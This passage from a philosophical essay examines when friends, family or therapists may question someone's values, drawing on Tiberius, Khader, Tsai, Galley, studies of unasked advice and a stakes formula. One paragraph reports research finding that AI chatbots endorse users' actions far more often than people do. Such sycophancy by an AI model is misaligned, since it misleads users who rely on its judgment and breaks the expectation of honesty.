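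Tiberius also argues on practical grounds that because changing one's values is hard, people need a reasonable prospect that the change will be good for them before they make the effort. A friend who condemns Danny's life by a standard he doesn't share gives him no such prospect. Mumford's own examples partly support this. The absent father's wife tells him that he would be more fulfilled if he spent time with his children, which appeals to something he presumably wants. Mumford's model of a challenging friend is Socrates in Plato's *Symposium*, who gets the young general Alcibiades to admit that he is wasting his time on politics and neglecting his own faults. Alcibiades has to see this for himself before it can help him.

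An objectivist can fairly answer that Alcibiades did not see it until Socrates challenged him. Blunt criticism from someone you admire may give you a concern you didn't have before, and a friend who waits for signs of that concern may wait too long. Neither Mumford nor Tiberius offers evidence of how often bluntness works this way, and the stories about it come mostly from people it worked for.

Tiberius has since suggested that the two sides may be answering different questions. According to ANU's announcement of her talk *Happy Immoralists and Satisfied Loners*, people disagree about whether someone without friends can live well because they take up two perspectives on well-being, which serve different practical interests. She thinks both are important. For example, a parent has good reason to encourage a small child to make friends, since the child has no settled preference yet. When a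 man has lived happily alone for forty years, a neighbour can still invite him to supper, but if he declines, the general importance of friendship gives her little reason to think he is making a mistake.

### Values shaped by deprivation or oppression

The contented slave came to value her life after other people had taken away every alternative. Philosophers call preferences like hers adaptive. The term comes from Jon Elster, who compared them to the preference of the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Serene Khader, Elster considered such preferences irrational because people form them through an unconscious process.

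A value's origin alone is a poor reason to doubt it. Everyone's values come partly from circumstances they didn't choose. A woman may have taken up the violin because her parents couldn't afford a piano, but that is no reason for her to love it less after thirty years.

Khader does not treat a preference's origin as sufficient either. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we believe they might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. The violinist's love of music is consistent with flourishing, so she wouldn't call it adaptive. Flourishing is an external standard, but Khader keeps it vague and minimal, and wants outsiders to work out the details with the people they hope to help.

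A value's origin is still evidence of whether it suits the person who holds it. If someone has held a value for twenty years, that is usually a sign that it suits her, but a much weaker one if she has never had the chance to try anything else. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with a violent husband for years before leaving him. Vasanti found the violence painful and bad, but seems to have thought that women had to put up with it. A helper who took her endurance for a value would have been questioning a value she never held.

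Many supposed cases of adaptive preference may involve values with none of these faults. A woman may stay in a bad situation only because every alternative within her reach is worse. Khader warns outsiders against mistaking such a choice for what the woman prefers overall, and against overlooking trade-offs that others have forced on someone. Her example is a woman who risks getting HIV from her husband because she depends on him for money and physical safety, and could lose both if she angered him. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. A helper can avoid many of these errors by asking the woman what she would do if she had her own income and a safe place to live. If she would leave at once, she needs those things rather than someone to question her values.

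In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and she proposes a list of central human capabilities, things that people should have a real opportunity to do or be. Her argument is convincing about governments. If a state built schools only where girls were already asking for them, it would fail the girls whom nobody had encouraged to want an education. An adult can also decline an opportunity, so offering it to her doesn't require anyone to judge her values. A friend who wants to tell a woman that her values are defective needs more than Nussbaum's argument, because he is making a claim about her in particular.

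Khader criticizes Nussbaum and others for suggesting that oppressed people generally fail to want what is good for them, when they usually fail to want it only in some parts of their lives. The reviewer doubts that these theorists overlooked the point, but it is still useful to a helper. Suppose a woman insists on eating after her husband and sons, but secretly saves money for her daughter's school fees. A helper could ask whether she wants her daughter to eat last too. Because the woman already wants something better for the girl, she may start to question whether she should eat last herself.

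The label may also keep someone from being believed. If a man who has used a wheelchair since childhood says that he likes his life as it is, a stranger may assume that he is just coping. The stranger would have believed a complaint, so nothing the man could say would count in favour of his life. He deserves the same hearing as anyone else who says they are content.

Khader admits that some people do not prefer to flourish, and that these are difficult cases for her approach. Suppose the woman who eats last spends two years with her sister in the city, where she earns her own money and eats with everyone else. She could stay, but she goes home and resumes the custom because she thinks it is right. She is healthy and at peace with her decision. An objectivist may still say that she deserves better. But she has now tried the alternative, so her lack of choice when she learned the custom gives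 a helper very little reason to doubt that it suits her.

### Objecting on behalf of other people

Mumford opens his essay with a scene from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Emma makes a joke at the expense of Miss Bates, a poor and insecure older woman, and Mr Knightley later tells Emma that it was "badly done". Mumford presents this as an act of friendship that makes Emma a better person, and perhaps it is. But Knightley's complaint is that Emma hurt Miss Bates, and he would have had just as much reason to make it if the joke had only benefited Emma.

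To question one of a person's values for her own sake, a helper has to know how it fits into her life as a whole. If she knows the facts and calmly answers that the value suits her, that is strong evidence that the helper is wrong. But her answer doesn't address a complaint that the value harms others. Whoever makes that complaint has to show that the value leads her to harm them and that she has no right to do so. An ambitious woman who wins a promotion disappoints her rivals, but they can't object to her ambition on that account unless she cheated. If Danny sets off to drive home drunk, his friend can take his keys to protect other people on the road without deciding whether getting drunk is good for him.

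Khader's reviewer suggests that adaptive preferences can also harm others by helping to sustain oppression. If a woman makes her daughters-in-law eat last, they have a complaint against her. Others have a much weaker complaint against a woman who only follows the custom herself, since she does little to sustain it and most of the harm falls on her.

Megan Fritts, a philosopher at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, tries to connect a person's own good more closely with the good of others. She argues that subjectivists can deny that morally horrible acts add to the well-being of the person who commits them. To do so, they must accept that several values bear on well-being, that some goods are objective even if they don't contribute to it directly, and that some of these values and goods are linked. If she is right, a subjectivist could tell a torturer who enjoys his work that it does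 him no good. But the main objection to torture would still be the harm to the victims.

People often mix the two complaints, perhaps because "I'm worried about you" sounds kinder than "you're being unfair to them". The absent father's wife tells him both that he is neglecting the children and that he is missing something good. If she said only that he would be happier at home, he might try it for a month, find that he was no happier, and go back to the office believing he had answered her, though his children would still hardly see him.

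## What else a helper needs before speaking

The absent father's wife can tell him that he is neglecting his children. If a new colleague told him the same thing, he would probably take offense, even if the colleague was right. So a helper who has found a real fault in someone's value may still lack a license to question it. Part of the reason is practical, since people seldom act on advice from the wrong person. But the father might also feel that the colleague had wronged him just by raising the subject, and several philosophers have tried to explain how that could be.

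### When giving reasons is disrespectful

Philosophers usually treat giving people reasons as the respectful way to change their minds. A bully or a manipulator gets around a person's judgment, while someone who offers reasons appeals to it. The philosopher George Tsai, in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), argues that offering reasons can itself be paternalistic. Paternalism, roughly, is interfering with someone's choices for her own good. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation that discusses Tsai at length, reports that on his view giving reasons is paternalistic when three things are true together:

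- the helper acts from distrust of the person's ability to gather and weigh evidence about her own good;
- he conveys that distrust to her, directly or indirectly;
- he intrudes on her deliberation, so that she can't work through the reasons independently and make the decision fully her own.

Tsai's main example is Claire, who has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from doctoral programs in philosophy. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and doubts that she will consider everything she should. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials about how women fare in each profession. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law, and nothing she says could change his mind.

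Even if every figure Peter gives is accurate, Claire has reason to resent his stepping in before she had a chance to look for herself. If she now chooses law, she may never know whether she would have chosen it without him.

Taken strictly, Tsai's conditions seem to rule out a lot of ordinary advice. Galley points out that people try to persuade someone only when they think she has missed something, so every attempt involves some distrust, which usually shows. He therefore treats all three conditions as matters of degree. Peter would have done little wrong if he had thought Claire might have missed one particular article and had mentioned it to her. Tsai allows that a helper can make a difference by hedging and by acknowledging that the decision is the other person's.

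Galley thinks much of what is wrong with Peter's conduct is that he gives reasons but won't listen to any. Galley draws on the philosopher Colin Marshall, who thinks respecting someone as a fellow reasoner includes being open to learning from her.

In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If so, the case doesn't show that rational persuasion at its best can be disrespectful. But in an earlier talk with the same title, Bondy (2022) granted that Tsai had identified something important about the paternalistic use of reasons.

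Whether Bondy is right depends on how demanding the ideal is. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, quotes Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition, on which one person rationally persuades another if he intentionally changes her attitude only by giving her reasons, and she changes it because she recognizes those reasons. If Claire chooses law because of the income figures, Peter has rationally persuaded her in this sense. But McKenna also calls it manipulative to appear to set out plain facts while picking the ones that favor your conclusion. Peter may have done this, since he probably left out the philosophers who love their jobs.

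Suppose instead that Peter writes a carefully balanced summary and is happy to discuss it, but Claire has told him that she wants to visit both departments before she talks to anyone. If he brings the summary to her room that night, he still seems to wrong her. In *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, the philosopher Ryan Davis (2017) agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be objectionable, but he thinks the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. That would explain this case, because Claire had asked her father to wait and he didn't.

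Davis's explanation is harder to apply when the person has said nothing either way. Liam has neither asked his friends what they think of his fiancé nor told them to keep quiet, so a friend has to guess from how he behaves. If he changes the subject whenever the wedding comes up, he probably doesn't want her opinion. If he stays behind after dinner to complain about his fiancé, he may be hoping she will say something. She will sometimes guess wrong, and an unwelcome question is occasionally worth asking, so it seems better to treat Liam's apparent reluctance as a strong reason for silence than as a veto.

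### Invited and uninvited questions

Suppose Liam asks, "Do you think I'm making a mistake?" On Davis's account, his friend can answer without wronging him, because she is doing what he wants. Tsai's account is less permissive, because although the invitation removes most of the intrusion, she could still insult Liam by answering as if he had never thought about his own marriage. Bondy's criticism is about the quality of the answer. If she mentions only the fiancé's faults, she falls short of honest persuasion whether or not Liam asked.

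When Liam hasn't asked, on Davis's account his friend has a reason to hold back if she can tell that he would rather not discuss it. On Tsai's account, not every uninvited question is wrong, since the friend may ask from simple curiosity or because she has noticed something Liam couldn't have seen. If Bondy is right, the friend has even more freedom to ask, as long as she is fair and would listen to the reply.

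An invitation also has limits. When Liam asks a friend for help with the guest list, he isn't asking what she thinks of the groom. When he asks her on the morning of the wedding whether he is doing the right thing, he probably wants someone to calm him down. If she is unsure what he wants, she can ask whether he would like her opinion or would rather she just listened. This lets him decline, but it also tells him that she has an opinion, and he may be left wondering what it is.

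An open question should be less intrusive than Peter's pile of statistics because it doesn't push the person towards one answer. "What is it like when you two disagree?" leaves Liam free to describe a happy relationship. "Don't you think you'd be happier without him?" pushes Liam to say yes, so his friend should judge it by the same standards as any other attempt to persuade him.

### When silence is disrespectful

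Galley holds that a helper who distrusts someone's judgment can still do wrong by saying nothing. In his example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and talks to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has faked the science. David has the evidence ready for his lecture, but he decides that Rebecca is incapable of weighing it and doesn't share it.

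Galley thinks David treats Rebecca paternalistically even though he does nothing to her. He builds on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that a refusal can be paternalistic. In her example, a woman won't help a friend with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies on others too much. If she explained this and persuaded him to try it alone, she would be leaving the matter to his judgment. But she flatly refuses for that reason, which puts her judgment in place of his. David likewise decides on Rebecca's behalf that reasons would be wasted on her.

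Galley says David should attribute her belief to an error, not an incapacity. If she has never seen reputable evidence, for example, he could try to supply it, as he would for anyone in his lecture hall. Galley makes a similar point about Tim, who drinks too much. If Tim's family arranges an intervention, they doubt his will to look after himself but still trust him to see the problem once they describe it. If they decide he is a lost cause, they have stopped trusting his judgment as well.

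Galley lists many acceptable reasons for keeping quiet. A person may not know enough to make the case, may be too shy to argue with a stranger, or may find the other person's views so hostile that engaging with them would harm her. The two may see the world too differently for argument to help, or Rebecca may be too busy serving six tables. So Galley mainly condemns one motive for silence, and the obligation to speak that he describes holds only when nothing outweighs it.

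He also writes about moral and political beliefs, which people expect to argue over. Whom Liam marries is much more his own business, so his friends have less of a duty to offer him their reasons. Also, a thought that David never reveals probably doesn't seriously wrong Rebecca. But Galley's argument applies to a friend who says "You can't reason with a man in love" and thinks she is being tactful. She has the same low opinion of Liam's judgment that Peter has of Claire's, and she hasn't given him a chance to prove her wrong. She could instead look for something specific he might have missed, such as how his fiancé speaks to waiters when Liam has left the table, and trust him to judge what it means.

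### Tiberius's four conditions

Tiberius approaches the problem from the person's well-being, asking when a helper is likely to do more good than harm. She thinks it can make sense to discount, ignore or override a person's values under four conditions:

1. The values are truly harmful to the person.
2. The person could change.
3. The helper and the person have a suitable relationship, which depends on trust, intimacy, the helper's skill in communicating and how far their lives are intertwined.
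4. The helper is in a good position to know all of this.

If Jane's husband intercepted her manuscripts, he ought to meet all four conditions in full. A friend who asks Jane whether it has to be novels interferes much less, so the conditions should be looser for the friend, though not all by the same amount.

The condition about harm is much weaker for a question. Tiberius thinks it can make sense to discount a value when the risk of bad consequences is minimal. She also says a teacher might help a student who asks for guidance by advising her to change her goals, a far less dire case than addiction or abuse. Before asking a question, the helper should only need to have noticed something specific that suggests a fault. Jane's friend might have noticed that she dreads sitting down to write, but a vague feeling that novelists are unhappy wouldn't be enough.

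Often nobody knows whether Jane could change until someone asks. Tiberius says that if Jane is never going to give up her dream, a long campaign to talk her into something else might do no good. Much less is lost if a single question fails, and her friend may learn from it that Jane would happily write songs. When change is plainly impossible, though, even a gentle question is unlikely to help. For example, asking a woman of seventy whether she should have been a dancer can only upset her.

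The knowledge requirement probably loosens the most when a helper only asks a question, because asking is a way to learn. Jane's husband would have to know a great deal about her before overriding her values, but her friend needs to know very little to ask how the writing has felt this year. The friend does need to be open to hearing that it has felt wonderful.

The condition about the relationship loosens the least. Jane can correct a friend who is wrong about the facts more easily than she can undo the hurt of being doubted. A stranger on a train who asks a novelist whether she has considered other work is being rude, even though he has claimed nothing and forced nothing on her.

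Repeating a question also makes it more intrusive. If the friend asks once in the spring, Jane can think about it or forget it, but asking every Sunday puts pressure on her. A friend who asks that often should meet stricter conditions, since Tiberius holds that they tighten as help becomes more intrusive.

### Who may say what to Liam

Tiberius gives no formula for combining the four parts of a suitable relationship. She uses "trust" to mean the person's confidence that the helper has her best interests at heart. Trust allows for honesty and makes the person more likely to accept help. Intimacy means understanding the person. Without it, advice can seem nosy or condescending.

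None of the parts is enough alone. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else, but they can't advise each other if they no longer trust each other's intentions. Many parents care about nothing more than their children's welfare, yet give poor advice because they still see them as they were in childhood. Someone who is both trusted and close may put things too clumsily for anyone to take in.

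A helper's strength in one area can sometimes make up for a weakness in another. A therapist knows less about Liam's daily life than his friends do, but she knows more about how people change, and he has come to her to talk about himself. Sharing a life with him can also compensate somewhat, because both people may suffer badly if nothing changes. Trust seems the hardest to replace. If Liam doesn't believe a helper is on his side, her knowledge and eloquence will just make him more wary.

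Liam doesn't trust his mother, which is why Tiberius thinks she should keep quiet. He would take even an accurate remark about his fiancé as a comment on his being with a man. She could tell her worries to one of his friends, who could then judge for herself. But if Liam found out that the friend was carrying messages from his mother, he might stop confiding in the friend too. It would be better for his mother to work on accepting him, even if he never becomes willing to listen to her about this wedding.

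Tiberius would allow Liam's therapist to be blunt, but an experiment on problem drinking suggests some caution. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking*, assigned 42 problem drinkers to confrontational counseling, gentler client-centered counseling, or a waiting list. The two styles did not differ clearly in their overall effect on drinking, but clients resisted the confrontational style more. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65). The study was small, and stubborn clients may have provoked their therapists into confronting them. Still, Liam's therapist may be entitled to speak bluntly but do better by asking questions.

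Tiberius thinks Liam's friends have to be careful, but they might find ways to talk about how the relationship affects his ability to get what is important to him. Suppose he has sung in a choir for ten years and hasn't gone since the engagement. A friend who has gone to his concerts can say she misses seeing him there and ask what happened. She knows the choir matters to him, and he has no reason to suspect her motives.

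She may also see some things about the relationship more clearly than he does. MacDonald and Ross (1999), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions About Dating Relationships*, asked university students, their roommates and their parents to judge the students' relationships and predict how long they would last. The students were more confident and optimistic than the others, but their predictions tended to be less accurate. Yet the students' ratings of the quality of their relationships were at least as good as the observers' ratings at predicting which relationships would last, so the students apparently knew what mattered but didn't use it in their predictions. Liam's friend therefore has some reason to trust her doubts about his future with this man, but she would do better to ask him what the relationship is like now than to tell him how it will end.

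Finally, suppose Liam runs a café with Sam and has started missing shifts after quarrels at home. Sam may ask about the quarrels, although the two are not especially close, because he has to cover the shifts. He should say that he is asking partly for his own sake. But sharing a business with Liam doesn't give Sam much standing to ask whether Liam feels loved.

### Why intimacy can remove the offense

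In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai says that discussions of paternalism usually focus on how much harm the person faces and how impaired her judgment is. He also considers who is interfering. A man who hides his friend's cigarettes out of concern for her health may do nothing objectionable, though an acquaintance who did the same would be overstepping.

Friends usually know more about us than other people do, but Tsai doesn't think that this fully explains why they are better placed to speak. If an acquaintance somehow learned everything that Liam's best friend knows about him, most of us would still expect the best friend to be the one to speak. Tsai also doesn't think that friends have tacitly agreed to interfere in each other's lives. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Owens, in which two colleagues who take the same bus home gradually become friends without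 either intending it. People who become friends this way have not consented to anything so definite.

Tsai's own explanation starts from the idea that friends let each other see fears and weaknesses they don't show most people. When a friend worries that Liam can't manage something alone, her worry rests on what he has chosen to show her. It needn't insult him, because he has already admitted to her that he is fallible. The same act can also mean different things from different people. A hospital visit is kind from a close friend but may be creepy from someone the patient barely knows.

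Intimacy doesn't always have this effect, as the case of Peter and his daughter Claire shows. Tsai notes that young adults in particular can experience their parents' help as a threat to their independence, and that help can make the recipient feel less than an equal. He thinks this matters less in a close friendship or marriage where each person depends on and helps the other. This suggests that Liam's friend can probably question his choices if he has questioned hers over the years and she has listened. If she has always been the one giving advice, more of it may confirm what he already suspects she thinks of him.

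A close friend's doubts may hurt more than a stranger's, even when the friendship keeps them from being insulting. Liam can shrug off the doubts of a man at the gym but not those of someone who knows him well, so a close friend needs to choose her words more carefully than she would if her right to speak were the only concern.

People may confide in AI assistants without sharing a life with them. Tiberius, who wrote *Artificially Yours* (2026), says in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that companion chatbots can give helpful advice but cannot care about us, at least for now. If so, Liam can rely on an assistant's information but can't trust it to care about his interests, and their relationship lacks the mutual vulnerability Tsai describes.

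Tiberius also worries that such chatbots are agreeable and flattering, which makes them more likely to agree too readily than to criticize too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models then in use endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. If Liam asks whether he is making a mistake, an assistant can reasonably ask what he values in the relationship and what his friends have noticed. It has much weaker grounds for volunteering a verdict on a man it usually knows only from Liam's account.

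### How people take unasked advice and candid feedback

Experiments give some support to the idea that help can hurt by conveying distrust. In *Effects of Social Support Visibility on Adjustment to Stress*, Bolger and Amarel (2007) studied 257 women who expected to perform a stressful task, such as giving a speech. Another student, secretly working with the researchers, gave some of the women advice directly and let others overhear it in a question she asked the experimenter. The direct advice either had no effect on the women's distress or increased it, while the overheard advice reduced it. The researchers found signs that direct help did harm by implying that the women couldn't cope.

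How much a person needs the help also matters. In *Receiving Instrumental Support at Work* (2003), Deelstra and colleagues had 48 temporary office workers do tasks in a simulated office, where a co-worker sometimes stepped in to help without being asked. The workers reacted badly when they had no problem or one they could solve themselves, but were roughly neutral when they were stuck. A friend who gives Owen unasked advice about law while he is managing well should expect him to react badly too.

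People may also suspect the motives of someone who volunteers advice. *How Employees React to Unsolicited and Solicited Advice in the Workplace* (Landis, Fisher and Menges, 2022) found that employees were more likely to see unsolicited advice as self-serving, and less likely to use it. Liam has the same suspicion of his mother, and apparently it can arise without a history like theirs.

Other experiments suggest that people keep quiet too often. In a field study reported in *"Just Letting You Know…"* (Abi-Esber et al., 2022), a researcher conducted surveys with a visible mark on her face, such as lipstick or chocolate. Only four of the 155 people who noticed told her. In five further experiments with 1,984 participants, people consistently underestimated how much others wanted constructive feedback. Some of these experiments used imagined or remembered situations, but in one, pairs of friends,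 roommates or romantic partners gave each other real feedback.

Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You Can Handle the Truth*, found that people make a similar error about honesty. They asked some participants to be completely honest in every conversation for three days, and in another experiment had people give negative feedback to someone close to them. Honesty was more pleasant, and less damaging to relationships, than people had predicted.

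These results conflict less than they seem to. A woman with chocolate on her face doesn't know it is there, and telling her implies nothing about her ability to run her life. The office workers already knew about their tasks and could see that somebody doubted them. Kluger and DeNisi (1996) pooled 607 results and found that feedback improved performance by about 0.4 of a standard deviation on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases. They argued that feedback works less well the more it directs attention to the self and away from the task.

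Nobody in these studies questioned a participant's marriage or vocation, and doubts about someone's values are about as personal as feedback gets. So the findings on candor don't show that Liam is eager to hear what his friends think, but they do suggest that a friend who feels sure he wouldn't want to know may be too sure. As in the experiments, she can tell him something he may not have noticed, such as "You haven't been to choir since March," rather than give her opinion of him, such as "I'm worried about your judgment."

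Abi-Esber and colleagues also found that people estimated more accurately how much another person wanted feedback when they imagined themselves in that person's position. Liam's friend could ask herself whether she would want to hear this in his place. Liam might feel differently, but she has known him long enough to remember how he reacted the last time somebody doubted one of his choices.

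## Whether higher stakes lower or raise the bar

The more Liam stands to lose, it seems, the less evidence his friend needs before she speaks. If the worst he faces is a dull marriage, she can wait until he seems ready to talk. If she sees bruises on his arm, she should probably ask about them that day, even though bruises can have many causes. But people also think that some decisions are too important for outsiders to meddle in. An aunt who suspects that her nephew isn't suited to the priesthood ought to be more certain than if she thought he had taken up the wrong hobby.

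These judgments are compatible, because people use the word "stakes" for at least three different things.

### What people mean by stakes

The stakes may be what someone will lose by keeping a faulty value. If Liam's fiancé is violent, Liam could lose his health or his life by staying devoted to him. A helper who is right about such a value may prevent a lot of harm by speaking, so she needs less certainty before she speaks.

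The stakes may also be what someone would lose by giving up a sound value. If the nephew does have a vocation and his aunt talks him out of it, he may spend forty years in an office wishing he had become a priest. The more he could lose in this way, the stronger her evidence should be.

Tiberius uses "stakes" in yet another sense when she writes "the more intrusive, the higher the stakes" to explain why her conditions are stricter for more drastic kinds of help. A drastic act is more likely than a question to cause pain, end a friendship or pressure someone into giving up a value she was right to hold. Tiberius thinks drastic measures are rarely a good way to stop a friend from making a dating mistake.

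These stakes can vary independently. A heavy smoker has a lot to lose by continuing and little to lose by stopping, while the nephew could lose a great deal whether he stays in the seminary or leaves. His aunt can also choose how intrusive to be. She could ask him what he looks forward to about the priesthood, or she could refuse to speak to him until he leaves the seminary.

### Abuse, addiction and cults

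In her example of the abusive relationship, Tiberius thinks the friend almost certainly needs to adjust her values, assuming she values the relationship at all. The harm of staying is severe. If the helper has misread the signs, the friend can say so and stay with her partner, though she may be angry that anyone suspected him. So a few worrying signs are enough to justify asking her, in private, whether she feels safe at home. The danger to her children is a further reason to ask, whether or not the relationship is good for her.

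But before urging her to leave that night, the helper would need to know where she could go, whether her partner would follow her, and what she would live on. The helper should also be careful about how to ask, because a well-meant text could put the woman in more danger if her partner reads her messages.

Tiberius treats drug addiction and falling into a cult as cases where a person's values are a "clear and present danger" to them, not merely less than ideal. She adds that a value may be so dysfunctional that it has no connection to the person's other values and rewards. Someone who gives up a value like that loses very little. Addiction often comes close to this in its late stages, when the drug no longer brings the addict any company or much pleasure. If Danny's friend is wrong, and Danny gets high only twice a year, her question has led only to an awkward evening. She would need far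 better evidence to justify locking him in a room until he is sober, if that could ever be justified.

Cults are harder, because the person may have a lot to lose either way. Tiberius has in mind someone who has belonged long enough to genuinely value taking part. Suppose Tom did enter his monastery and has lived there for three years. He has given it his savings and writes home twice a year, and his sister thinks it is a cult. If she is right, he is losing his money and his family, and perhaps his health. If she is wrong, he has found a life that suits him, and she would be attacking the most important thing in it.

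Many respectable monasteries ask members to give up their property and see little of their relatives, so she can't conclude much from those facts. It would help her more to learn whether Tom is free to leave, whether he may disagree with the people in charge, and whether he sees a doctor when he is ill. If the group tells members to avoid relatives who criticize it, a blunt letter could cause her to lose touch with him, and then nobody outside would know if he needed help. Even if the danger is great, she might do best to begin by asking what his days are like.

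### A formula for the bar

A simple calculation shows how these considerations pull against each other. It is only an illustration, since nobody could measure these quantities for a real friend. Suppose that

- p is the chance that the value is faulty;
- r is the chance that questioning mends it if it is faulty;
- B is how much the person gains if that happens;
- q is the chance that questioning dislodges the value if it is sound;
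- D is how much the person loses if that happens;
- C is the cost of asking, such as hurt feelings, which she bears in either case.

If the value is faulty, asking brings an average gain of rB. If it is sound, asking brings an average loss of qD. The chances of these two cases are p and 1 − p, so asking does more good than harm when

prB > (1 − p)qD + C.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(rB + qD) > C + qD. The helper should therefore ask when

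p > (C + qD) / (rB + qD).

The right-hand side is the bar. Suppose that a question fixes one faulty value in five (r = 0.2), dislodges one sound value in twenty (q = 0.05), and has a drawback of 2 whatever the outcome. If B and D are both 100, the bar is 7/25, or 0.28, so a friend may ask even if she thinks the value is probably fine. If B and D are both 10, the bar is 2.5/2.5, or 1, so even if she were certain the value was faulty, she would only break even by asking.

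| Gain from mending a faulty value (B) | Loss from dislodging a sound one (D) | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.21 |

The addict's case resembles the second row, and the nephew's may resemble the fourth. When B and D rise together, the bar falls only because the burden of asking stays the same and matters less by comparison. If asking carried no burden, the bar would be 0.2 whenever B and D were equal, however serious or trivial the subject. With these values of r and q, equal B and D never bring the bar below 0.2, however large they become, so high stakes can't make up for having no particular reason to doubt someone's value.

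The bar also depends on the chances of changing the person's mind. If Jane is so devoted to novels that a question has only a 1 in 50 chance of moving her, the bar is 1 even with B and D at 100. A famous professor might easily change an eighteen-year-old's mind, whether or not she was mistaken. If r and q are both 0.2 for him, his bar is 0.55, about twice that of the friend who is harder to believe. People with a lot of influence should therefore have better grounds before they question anyone's values.

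The formula also supports Tiberius's claim that the conditions become stricter as help becomes more intrusive. Suppose Jane's brother threatens to stop lending her money unless she gives up novels. If her value is faulty, this might work twice as often as a question (r = 0.4), but it might also make her abandon a sound value much more often (q = 0.3), and it would cause more bitterness (C = 15). With B and D at 100, the bar rises to 0.64.

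Clearing that bar still wouldn't make the threat his best choice. If he is 70 percent sure that novels are wrong for Jane, the threat has an expected benefit of 4, compared with 10.5 for asking her. He would have to be about 84 percent sure for the threat to do better. Even then, he could learn more about how she feels by asking first and threatening later.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula depends only on how the person's life turns out. It might justify Peter's giving Claire the pile of statistics if she were likely enough to be happier as a lawyer. Tsai notes that people often think the case for interfering grows stronger as the danger grows. But Claire could resent her father's distrust and intrusion even if they left her better off.

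It seems better to treat respect partly as a limit on the ways of helping that a helper may consider at all. A gentle question rarely comes near that limit, while tricks and threats often do. Simply adding disrespect to C, with the other drawbacks of asking, may be adequate for a small slight. But then a large enough benefit would justify any amount of disrespect, and few people think that friends may humiliate a competent adult whenever it would do him enough good. Tsai doubts that any rule could settle how to balance respect against someone's good. He calls judging this well an art, and part of practical wisdom.

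The formula also leaves out the good a question can do even if Jane changes nothing. She may be glad that somebody noticed how tired she looks, or may better understand why she writes. The bar could therefore be lower for a friend who asks kindly than the formula gives.

In practice, the biggest danger is probably that the helper will misjudge the stakes or the odds. A frightened mother may overestimate both how bad her son's choice would be and how likely it is to be a mistake, and each error makes it easier to justify questioning his values. She can guard against this by asking herself how sure she would be if the same evidence concerned something harmless.

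### The sliding scale in medicine

Doctors face a related problem when they assess decision-making capacity, which is roughly the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. A patient who has this capacity may usually refuse even life-saving treatment, but if he lacks it, someone else decides for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes two ways an assessor can fail morally: by not protecting a person who can't decide for himself, and by taking the decision away from a person who can.

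Some bioethicists think the assessment of a patient's capacity should be stricter when the patient's choice is riskier. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin trace the history of this idea, known as a sliding scale, in *Risk and Capacity*. James Drane, who proposed different standards for different levels of risk, summed it up in the 1980s as "The greater the risk, the stricter the standard." Buchanan and Brock likewise argued in *Deciding for Others* (1986) that the standard should depend partly on the expected harm or benefit of the patient's choice. The usual rationale is that the assessment has to balance respecting the patient's autonomy against protecting his well-being.

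Under the sliding scale, a patient in danger has to meet a stricter standard. This makes it easier for a doctor to step in, so the scale works like a lower bar for the helper.

But on a sliding scale, the same patient might have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. This could happen when doctors recommend a safe treatment for a dangerous condition, because accepting it carries little risk and refusing it could be fatal. Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that it is strange to say one answer takes much less ability than the other, since a patient has to understand and weigh the consequences of both to choose between them. Elyn Saks added another objection, which Shipsides and colleagues consider her most challenging. The scale depends on how harmful a choice is, but the patient and the assessor may disagree about what counts as harm.

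*Risk-related standards of competence are a nonsense* (Pickering and colleagues, 2022) rejects the sliding scale outright. It responds to Rob Lawlor, who had defended the scale with Ian Wilks's example of a moderately skilled acrobat. Wilks and Lawlor think we would call the acrobat competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Pickering and colleagues reply that the net makes the acrobat safer, not more competent, as Douglas (2022) reports in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*. They allow that a harder decision might call for more ability, but a risky decision need not be hard. Stepping back from a cliff edge is easy, for example, while choosing between two similar flats can be difficult.

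Douglas thinks both sides may be partly right. The ability a patient needs to decide for himself may be the same whatever the risk. But assessors can't observe that ability directly, so they have to choose how hard a test to set. A harder test passes fewer patients who lack the ability but fails more who have it. Doctors mostly offer treatments that are good for their patients, so if an assessor wrongly passes a patient, the patient will probably benefit if he accepts treatment and miss out if he refuses. Douglas concludes that this gives assessors a practical reason to set a harder test for refusals.

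Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, also defend a threshold that varies with risk. They picture scores from 0 to 100, with a zone of uncertainty in the middle. A single fixed threshold would lie at the midpoint of that zone. Using it instead of a variable threshold would wrongly fail more patients making low-risk decisions and wrongly pass more patients making high-risk ones.

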